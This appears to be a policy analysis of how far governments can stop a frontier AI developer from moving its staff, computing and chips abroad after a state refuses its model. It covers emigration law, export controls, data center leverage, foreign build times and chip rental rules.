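Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, ran his company from Dubai and held French and UAE citizenship. French police arrested him in August 2024 when he landed near Paris. Investigating judges accused him of complicity in crimes that users had committed through the app, including the distribution of child sexual abuse images, and of refusing to give information to the authorities. The most serious charge carries up to ten years in prison. The judges set bail at €5 million, ordered him to report to the police twice a week and barred him from leaving France.

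No court has tried Durov yet. The judges let him travel to Dubai in 2025 and lifted the remaining travel restrictions that November. In July 2026, they questioned him for a fourth time, for more than six hours. Петров's *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции* (2026), published by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, reports that Durov's lawyers said there was still no evidence to support the accusations after nearly two years. *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, reports that the lawyers also plan to challenge the proceedings in France and at the European level.

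Russia has since opened its own case. On 29 July 2026, it charged Durov with aiding terrorism, alleging that Ukrainian spies had used Telegram to organise attacks, according to The National's *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with 'aiding terrorism'* (2026). Russia is also seeking his arrest. Telegram's official X account soon posted a picture of Durov making an obscene gesture, according to CBS News' *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism, seeks his arrest*.

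Russia and France could both claim jurisdiction over Durov because Telegram had users there, but France was able to arrest him because he landed there. Within a month of the arrest, long before any trial, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests. Durov may have had other reasons for the change, but the timing suggests that detaining a founder can get a company to change its policy even when it has little else in the country.

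The French charges against Durov depend less on local users than the American case against Zhao did. They concern crimes with users or victims in France, but the judges also accuse him of ignoring requests from French investigators. According to Петров, Durov has said that Telegram would leave the French market rather than meet officials' demands. Leaving would limit future offences but would not end the investigation into past ones.

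Neither case involved a state punishing a founder for serving only foreigners. A home state that wanted to do this after refusing a model would need a law covering either training itself or its citizens' work abroad.

### Forbidding people to work for a developer

The United States has a law of the second kind for chips. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country, and they also restrict what "US persons" may do for certain foreign projects. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, people with refugee or asylum status, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

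On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department applied these restrictions to advanced chip factories in China. A US person now needed a licence to help such a factory develop or make chips above certain technical thresholds, even if everything they worked with was foreign. Help could include shipping equipment, servicing it or arranging for someone else to do either. For example, an American engineer could break US law by repairing a Dutch machine at such a factory in Wuhan without a licence.

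#### What American staff in China did

Companies reacted within days. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. The US toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American engineers to stop development work, and Yangtze Memory reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

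The rule affected senior executives. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Online claims that every American in the Chinese chip industry had resigned overnight were exaggerated. Some people moved to other duties, and the Commerce Department soon clarified that routine administrative work did not need a licence. In 2023, it also exempted most individuals working for companies based in the United States or close allies.

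Others gave up their US citizenship. Gerald Yin, who spent years at Intel and Applied Materials before founding the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was a US citizen when the rule took effect. By 2025, AMEC's filings listed him as Chinese. Renouncing citizenship takes time and requires an appointment at a US consulate. Wealthy people may also owe tax as though they had sold all their assets, which could be a very large bill for the founder of an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

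#### Could the same rule cover AI work?

Extending these controls to an American-founded AI developer in Abu Dhabi would be harder. Congress authorised controls on US persons' activities connected to specific uses, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department justified the chip rule by linking advanced chips to such uses. In May 2025, it warned that US persons might need a licence to support AI training for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A commercial chatbot trained in the UAE falls well outside that warning.

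The president has a broader option under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once an emergency is declared, the president can block transactions that involve a foreign interest. If the Treasury put the relocated developer on its sanctions list, Americans could not ordinarily work for it without a licence. The developer's foreign registration would make the required foreign interest easier to show.

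A ban on US persons would still miss many key people if they moved abroad. A French researcher on a work visa is a US person while in San Francisco, but not after moving to Abu Dhabi. An American colleague who made the same move would remain covered for as long as they kept their citizenship.

The June order against Anthropic divided staff in the opposite way. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the order barred foreign employees from the technology but not, in principle, their American colleagues. Such an order can stop much of a laboratory from working on a particular model as soon as the company receives it.

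### Why democracies rarely stop people leaving

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States and most other democracies have ratified, protects the right to leave one's own country. A government may restrict that right only by law and only when necessary for reasons such as national security. The US Supreme Court held in 1958 that the liberty protected by the Constitution includes the freedom to travel abroad. A judge can take the passport of someone who faces criminal charges, but knowing how to train a frontier model is not grounds for a charge.

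The government can revoke a passport on national security grounds. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had been exposing the agency's officers abroad. But Agee was already living in Europe and later travelled on passports from other countries. Revocation works better on someone who has not yet left the country, and revoking the passports of hundreds of engineers who face no criminal charges would invite lawsuits.

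China has fewer such constraints. Its exit law lets officials stop citizens who may endanger national security from leaving the country, and the developer DeepSeek has reportedly held some employees' passports. Chinese authorities imposed exit bans on the founders of Manus.

#### What keeps staff in place

American developers pay much of their researchers' income in shares. Staff usually earn these over several years and, at a private company, can sell them only when the company allows it. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single arranged sale. Someone who resigns to join a new company abroad gives up any shares they have not yet earned. But shares tie people to the company rather than the country, so if the whole developer moves, they may be a reason to move with it.

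A researcher on an H-1B visa, the main US permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Many are also waiting for permanent residence and would put that at risk by moving abroad. The government could threaten to cancel their visas, but doing so would force them abroad, which is what it wants to prevent.

Families also make staff slower to relocate, since partners have jobs and children are at school. A researcher in San Francisco who dislikes a government decision can usually find other well-paid AI work nearby, and California makes this easier by refusing to enforce most noncompete agreements. In Britain, where such agreements can be valid, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff out of rival companies for up to a year while still paying them.

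Trade-secret law limits what departing employees can take with them. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese companies. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and the law covers US citizens' conduct abroad. Employees may still take their skills and general knowledge. Because the law protects the owner of the secrets, it does little to stop a developer from taking its own secrets abroad. A state that wants to prevent that has to rely on export controls.

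### Where the researchers are

MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those in its top 20% for 2022, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In the top 2%, the shares were 57% and 12%, with another 8% in Britain. These figures are several years old and count only people who publish. Frontier developers now keep much of their best work secret, so the figures may not reflect where those companies' most valuable staff are.

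Among the top 20% of AI researchers working at US institutions, 38% came from China and 37% from the United States, judging by where they took their first degrees. A US rule that follows citizens abroad would not reach many of the others if they left. Most seem content to stay, however. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions.

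The US government has much less leverage over Chinese developers' staff. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Those researchers have no US visa to lose, and few are likely to have US citizenship.

A developer can also spread its staff across countries gradually. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, where they can hire new researchers and transfer existing ones. Doing this over several years would break no emigration law and might attract little attention, whereas moving several hundred people in the month after a refusal would be impossible to hide.

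### Can people who leave start again?

Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European attempt. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, where both had worked on the Llama language models. They founded the company in April 2023, raised €105 million by June and released their first model in September. It had only 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but it beat a Llama model almost twice its size on many standard tests. By September 2025, investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion.

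A small group with the right experience can therefore build a useful model within months, without taking its former employer's weights. Catching up with that employer is harder. Mistral's models have remained behind the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which was a large round for Europe, but OpenAI had agreed a round of up to $40 billion that March.

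Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reached the frontier. It released its first public Claude model about two years later and has since raised tens of billions of dollars. But its founders stayed in San Francisco, close to investors, cloud companies and the people they wanted to hire. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months with about ten employees. It kept one office in California and opened another in Tel Aviv. Reputation attracts money quickly, though Safe Superintelligence has taken much longer than Mistral to turn that money into a product.

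Mistral's founders also had an easier departure than researchers leaving after a refusal would. All three already worked in Paris, so they changed employers without emigrating, and no government objected. Two American venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, led Mistral's early funding rounds, and it trained its models on chips from the US company Nvidia. Researchers who left California against the US government's wishes could probably start a company just as fast, but they might have to do without American money and chips.

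## How much of a developer's computing could move abroad, and how quickly?

Engineers who leave California can be at work in another country within weeks, but to train a frontier model they need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Most such buildings are in the United States.

### What a state can do to a data center

A government can control a data center more easily than it can control a company's staff or model weights, because the building is too big to hide and needs a constant supply of electricity. To stop a refused model from training in Texas, a US official could inspect the site, cut off its power, seize its machines or order the operator to stop serving the developer.

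Federal agents can already search a data center if they persuade a judge that it probably contains evidence of a crime, such as a developer's willful violation of an export control order. Routine visits to check that a training run has stopped would need a new law. Congress has authorized routine workplace inspections, but the Supreme Court held in 1978 that inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers. Inspectors would also need the operator's logs, because servers look much the same whether they are training a refused model or answering customers' questions.

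Enforcing a refusal by cutting off electricity would also require new law. American utilities generally have to serve customers on equal terms, and they disconnect them for reasons such as unpaid bills or danger to the grid. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users, including data centers, to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected in a grid emergency. The equipment needed to enforce a decision about AI may therefore already be in place, but the law provides it only to prevent blackouts.

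Some sites also generate their own electricity, which usually requires an air pollution permit. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis before it had formal permits. Regulators can act against such turbines, but if they did so only because of a refused model, the owner could argue in court that they were misusing pollution law.

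If a developer has committed a crime, police can seize its machines as evidence under existing law, and for some offences a court can order their forfeiture. In June 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne took racks of servers from a building in Virginia and knocked unrelated businesses offline. A modern AI site would be harder to empty, because a rack of 72 current Nvidia chips weighs more than a tonne and depends on liquid cooling. Agents would probably leave it in place and forbid anyone to use it. If the developer rents the rack, it belongs to a company like Amazon, which can say that it did nothing wrong.

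An order to the operator is quicker and does less damage. Amazon or Microsoft can close a customer's account remotely within minutes, while the data center keeps serving its other customers. If the Treasury puts a foreign developer on its sanctions list, US operators have to stop dealing with it. An American developer has more protection, because the government would normally have to show a court that the developer was breaking a law. An injunction against the developer would then also bind a cloud company that knew about the order and kept helping. So the government needs a law that makes the training illegal more than it needs a special power over data centers.

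State-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, so officials who wanted to cut a data center's power would not have to persuade a private utility or an independent regulator.

### Where the computing is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the American share as almost three quarters as of May 2025.

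More recent data are similar. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI last revised its database of chip imports on 12 November 2026. The older figure of 75% counts known clusters, while the newer one is based largely on customs records, so the small drop does not show that computing is leaving the United States. Smuggled chips make China's share hard to measure.

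Epoch's separate database of data centers covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. The five largest in it are all American. Colossus 2 in Memphis is first, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, is second, with 1,037 megawatts. The foreign sites Epoch AI names are in Malaysia. In an earlier version of the list, Epoch AI ranked the bigger of them, DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, fifth in the world, with 473 megawatts.

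These rankings probably miss some foreign sites. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, and most of its entries are American. But an unlisted foreign cluster would have to be enormous to change the overall pattern. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

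### How much the leading developers use

Researchers often count compute in H100 equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five American-owned laboratories at the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
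| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The total is about 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.9 million of it and rent nearly all of theirs from a small number of companies, so outside companies own about half of the five laboratories' computing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

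A developer that rents its computing can leave a country more easily in one respect, because it has no buildings to sell. But it cannot take the rented chips with it. To move to Abu Dhabi, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to find new capacity there, and might still owe money for the capacity it had left in the United States. Google could in principle move its own chips, but it would have to take them away from another part of its business.

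The amounts have grown a good deal since those estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and cites an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's at 1.4. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. Some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor for up to $15 billion a year. If a company with Anthropic's money has to rent from a rival, there can't be much spare capacity for a developer that needs it quickly.

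### What is on offer abroad

In March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe. Leicht replied in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that they were treating Anthropic like an ordinary software firm. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips coming online at a single American project, while EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme, had about 57,000 accelerators in total.

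The ratio of almost 18 to one overstates the gap a little because a Trainium2 is weaker than an H100. It also leaves out Europe's private data centers, but including them would not narrow the gap much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

Much of the computing capacity that other countries have advertised is still under construction. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. Seventeen months later, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected start date for the first 200 megawatts. Amazon has run ordinary cloud data centers in the UAE and Bahrain for years,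 but these are not frontier training sites.

Britain's best-known public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has run all 5,448 of its Nvidia chips since July 2025. In Norway, the cloud company Nscale runs a site of about 30 megawatts at Glomfjord. The much larger Stargate Norway project near Narvik was announced in 2025 with a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. India's government offers researchers and start-ups access to about 38,000 chips at several commercial providers. The 473 megawatts in Johor Bahru exceed what is already running in all three countries' examples, although other customers presumably use that site already.

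Whether this is enough depends on what the developer wants to do. Suppose it wants to finish one refused model with a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and typically achieves around 40% of that in training. The time needed is therefore

time in seconds = 10^27 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

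Isambard-AI would need more than 14 years. All 57,000 EuroHPC accelerators would need about 17 months if they were as fast as H100s and were in one place. The Malaysian site would need about 12 weeks, since it could hold around 340,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment.

A developer could finish a refused model at one large foreign site if the owner cleared out its other customers and the developer obtained any export licences it needed. A state therefore can't assume that the model will stay unfinished just because most compute is American. Keeping a frontier laboratory going abroad is much harder. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute served users, and earlier estimates suggest that most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that rented the Malaysian site for 12 weeks might finish its model but would have little compute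 left for designing the next one.

### Why time to power matters most

A developer that cannot rent enough computing has to build data centers. Time to power is the time from deciding to build a data center until it has electricity and is running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure a shorter period, from the main approvals to the first working chips, so their estimates leave out much of the search for land and permits.

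One paper models the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over 12 years, including its costs, taxes and likely revenue. In the United States, the site is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million, a doubling of electricity prices by $441 million, the loss of typical state tax breaks by $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers by $172 million.

Chips cost so much more than electricity that power prices have limited influence on where to build. Computing equipment makes up about 70% to 80% of the cost of building a site, and it costs about the same in Texas as in Finland. A 100-megawatt site can earn almost $200 million a month at first, so a late start means lost revenue. If the owner is an AI developer, the delay also postpones its next model and leaves it with fewer customers to fund the one after that.

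*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper covering 85 countries, also found that cheap power gives a country only a small advantage. The cost of producing compute differs by only 12% to 20% between countries, and problems with regulation, finance or trust can easily cancel that out. Lokshin puts more weight than the Carnegie study on whether investors believe a government's promises. That credibility would matter even more to a developer that had just left another country because of its government.

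The fastest builders rarely wait for a grid connection. In the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow 18 months to build a site with its own gas turbines and 30 months for one that needs a grid connection. New Carlisle had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. The wait for a connection alone can last five to seven years in Britain and up to ten in the Netherlands, though a site with its own generators can start sooner. Turbines also have a waiting list, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

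The country figures are rough because the Carnegie team had good data on 20 American projects but only a few comparable sites in most other countries, and relied partly on judgment. The ranking could also change easily, since a one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth.

### Replacing one gigawatt

The table shows the case of a developer that loses one gigawatt of American computing on 1 January 2027. With recent hardware, that is about a million H100 equivalents, nearly as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The table is based on the generous assumption that another country approves a replacement site the same day. It applies the Carnegie times to first operation, then a year in which capacity rises steadily to the full gigawatt.

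| Host state | Months to first operation | First chips run | Full gigawatt | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | November 2028 | November 2029 | 2.3 gigawatt-years |
| United Kingdom | 34 | November 2029 | November 2030 | 3.3 gigawatt-years |
| South Korea | 40 | May 2030 | May 2031 | 3.8 gigawatt-years |
| Germany | 42 | July 2030 | July 2031 | 4.0 gigawatt-years |

The last column is the capacity multiplied by the sum of the years of waiting and half the year of growth. For the UAE, that is 1 × (22/12 + 1/2), or about 2.3, so the developer loses as much computing as its old site would have done in two years and four months.

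These dates may be optimistic, because the Carnegie estimates are for a site a tenth as big. Before the UAE redesigned its campus, Epoch's median forecast was that 1.4 gigawatts would be complete there in January 2028, 32 months after the announcement. A project on the same schedule starting in January 2027 would finish in September 2029, close to the date in the table. However, the US and UAE presidents both backed that campus, and a developer moving abroad to escape US government pressure would not have the US president's support.

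According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a data center typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment would account for $21 billion to $24 billion of that, so cheap land or labour would save the developer little. A cloud company could cover the cost upfront and recover it through rent, but its lenders would want to know how the developer planned to earn money without its home market.

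Competitors would keep adding computing power while the developer built its replacement abroad. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued until November 2029, the industry would then be adding about 13 times as much each quarter as at the start of 2027. Growth may well slow before then, but even at half that rate, the new gigawatt would be a much smaller share of the world's computing than the one it replaced.

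One gigawatt is also only a fifth or a sixth of the capacity forecasters expected OpenAI or Anthropic to have by the end of 2026. Replacing all five or six gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $180 billion and require at least the entire Abu Dhabi campus as first planned.

Most of the delay comes from starting to build abroad only after the refusal. A developer that already had a gigawatt of computing abroad could send its weights there and resume work within days, if the law allowed the transfer. Leicht argues that America's allies should aim for something like this, by gradually attracting a sizeable minority of American developers' computing instead of trying to lure a whole company. A government that wants to keep its leverage should therefore watch where developers build while relations are still good.

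### Training far from users

Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power and chips, because no customer is waiting for each step. A developer can train a model in a remote part of Norway, then copy the finished weights to data centers near its users. Some legal limits remain, such as copyright law, which may make frontier training difficult in certain countries.

Running a model near its users reduces delay, though for a chatbot the benefit is small. Singapore is about 13,600 kilometres from San Francisco, and light in a fibre-optic cable travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer spend at least 0.14 seconds in transit. Someone who waits ten seconds for a model to write a page will hardly notice. The delay might matter for controlling a factory robot or interpreting live speech. Many countries also require companies to process certain kinds of data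 locally.

A developer needs only one or two large sites for training but may want smaller ones in many countries to serve users. Losing a serving site in Frankfurt would slow the service down or cut off some customers, while losing the main training site could stop work on the next model. A home state that wants to stop training should therefore care more about who controls the few largest sites than about the many places where the finished model runs.

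### The host state's power

A developer that moves its training to Abu Dhabi gives the UAE the powers that the United States had over its old site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may be able to compel companies to hand over data or change how they operate. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, hosts could also use them to pressure the United States in a diplomatic dispute. The paper is about risks to American security, but a developer that left to escape American control would face the same problem and have no government to intervene on its behalf.

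The UAE builds quickly partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. They could presumably also tell those utilities to stop supplying the projects. In the United States, a developer deals with separate utilities, regulators and courts, and can turn to one to contest another's decision. This process slows construction but helps the developer resist a government that wants to shut it down.

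A developer that moves its computing abroad may still be subject to its home government. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where AI companies have their headquarters and countries where the work takes place, and notes that neither connection alone gives a government control. If the developer rents from Amazon in the UAE, the Emirati authorities control the land and the power supply, but the United States can still give orders to Amazon, so the developer has to satisfy both governments. Renting from an Emirati company would weaken US leverage, though US export licences might still govern the chips.

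#### The attacks of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power failures, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence work. Iran later threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi.

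The attacks have already changed what the UAE plans to build. In September, Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the government was quietly revising the 5-gigawatt project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of the single ten-square-mile campus. Dispersal makes the computing harder to destroy, but also harder to use for one large training run, since the sites would need very fast links between them.

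War would also make the UAE less competitive economically. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a prolonged conflict that delays construction by a year, raises the cost of everything except computing equipment by 20% and adds annual insurance premiums of 1% of the site's cost. For a one-gigawatt site costing $30 billion, the insurance alone would be about $300 million a year. Under these conditions, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth, behind Finland, Canada and others. Power is a further limit. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

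### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers on satellites, where sunlight is plentiful and there is no local opposition. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025, but a gigawatt data center would need around a million H100s and a few square kilometres of solar panels. States would also keep legal authority over developers in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Only a state that launches the satellite, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility for it can register the satellite. A developer therefore can't simply sell its satellite to a company in a friendlier country and change the registration. An American company also needs a US licence to launch from foreign soil,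 so its home state would have more control over a data center in orbit than over one in Abu Dhabi.

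## Can a state cut off chips, cloud services and the model itself?

A developer that rebuilds in Abu Dhabi or Johor Bahru needs chips, and nearly all of the best ones are subject to US export law even though a Taiwanese company makes them. The United States can therefore slow down a developer on another continent. It has much less control over chips that are already abroad, and no general US rule currently appears to stop a company from sending its own model weights to most other countries.

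### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a developer shipping its own chips from Texas to its own building in Singapore is exporting them under these rules, even though no sale takes place.

The EAR also cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes in an item's user or use within a foreign country). A developer that lawfully sent chips to Malaysia may therefore need new permission to give them to a Malaysian partner.

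To find out whether the Singapore shipment needs a licence, the developer would work through five questions:

1. Do the EAR cover the item? They cover everything inside the United States, US-made goods anywhere and some foreign-made goods.
2. How does BIS classify it? Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them have their own entries on the Commerce Control List, which depend mainly on computing performance.
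3. Where is it going? BIS sorts countries into groups, and the same chip may travel freely to one and need a licence for another.
4. Who will use it, and for what? Some buyers and some uses, such as weapons programmes, require a licence even for ordinary goods.
5. Does an exception apply? If not, the developer has to apply for a licence. A standing executive order gives agencies 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president.

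Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil have needed a licence unless a qualifying company headquartered in the United States will receive or use them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The San Francisco developer could probably ship its chips to Singapore, but it would need a licence from BIS if it had moved its headquarters there first.

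BIS can change these rules quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual public notice and comment. It can also tell a single company that a product needs a licence. In April 2025, it did this with Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The June order to Anthropic also applied to one company.

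### The list of barred parties

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and people. Suppliers generally need a licence to provide them with anything subject to the EAR. Officials from several departments vote on additions, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse licences for listed companies.

The statute authorises a list of "foreign persons", as BIS notes in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A Delaware company in San Francisco is not a foreign person, but it would become one if it redomiciled to Singapore, exposing it to a trade sanction that does not apply to it at home.

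Listing a developer does not automatically restrict exports to its subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that change six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS may have to list a developer's subsidiaries one by one, although a supplier still breaks the rules if it knows the shipment is really for the listed parent.

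### How US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law can still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, even if it contains no American parts. The rule extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to certain goods that foreign companies make directly from US technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made from such technology.

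TSMC's factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers rely on American software. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each with its own list of products and of destinations or barred parties. BIS cannot search a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's help, but it can threaten to stop TSMC's supply of American machines, spare parts and software. For that reason, Redwood Research expects chipmakers to cut off a developer if Washington tells them to.

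The foreign direct product rule eventually cut Huawei off from chips made by TSMC. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making its chips in Taiwan because the rule did not yet cover them. BIS extended the rule to Huawei in May 2020 and tightened it in August, and TSMC stopped shipping that September. Huawei had used those 16 months to stockpile chips, but its revenue still fell by 29% in 2021. In 2023, it released a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory, which American officials had hoped to prevent.

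A developer leaving the United States would probably get much less time than Huawei did. BIS already has the legal template from that case and could list the company and apply the foreign direct product rule on the same day. Unless the developer moved to China, it would also lack Chinese state funding for a replacement supply chain.

#### What other governments control

Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI chips from leaving its factories without using American law. It requires export licences for sensitive technology and added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. That September, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days. Taiwan was willing to use chip exports in a political dispute, though this one was unrelated to AI safety.

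The Netherlands and South Korea control earlier steps in production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The American company Micron makes nearly all the rest.

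Neither the Dutch nor the Korean government would have much immediate influence over a single developer. Developers do not buy from ASML, and a Dutch export ban on new machines would affect TSMC and all of its customers, probably years later. Korea could cut the supply of memory faster, but the memory goes to chip companies, so Korea would have to persuade or order them to drop a particular buyer. Both countries matter more as partners in a US-led blockade, which they could weaken if they objected.

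### Renting chips instead of buying them

Five American hyperscalers, the companies that own most of the world's large data centers, held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% includes China's share and that of smaller American providers such as CoreWeave, so independent providers outside the US and China hold much less than 29%.

US orders can bind these companies' foreign data centers too, and some of their chips are hard to get anywhere else. Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's processors, which outsiders mostly use through those two companies. If it lost both suppliers, it would have to find other hardware and adapt its software to it.

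#### Why renting escaped export law

When a customer in Singapore rents chips in Virginia, the customer sends in data and instructions and receives the results, but no chip leaves the United States. BIS has tried since 2009 to clarify how the EAR apply to the internet, according to Latham & Watkins, but it has not treated cloud computing as an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that BIS still held this position in January 2026.

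A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era attempt to govern the spread of chips and models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that, once the repeal was official, no US export control would restrict renting out chips that a company had lawfully obtained.

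The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote chip rental. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, argued that the existing statute did not explicitly address remote access. The House bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first.

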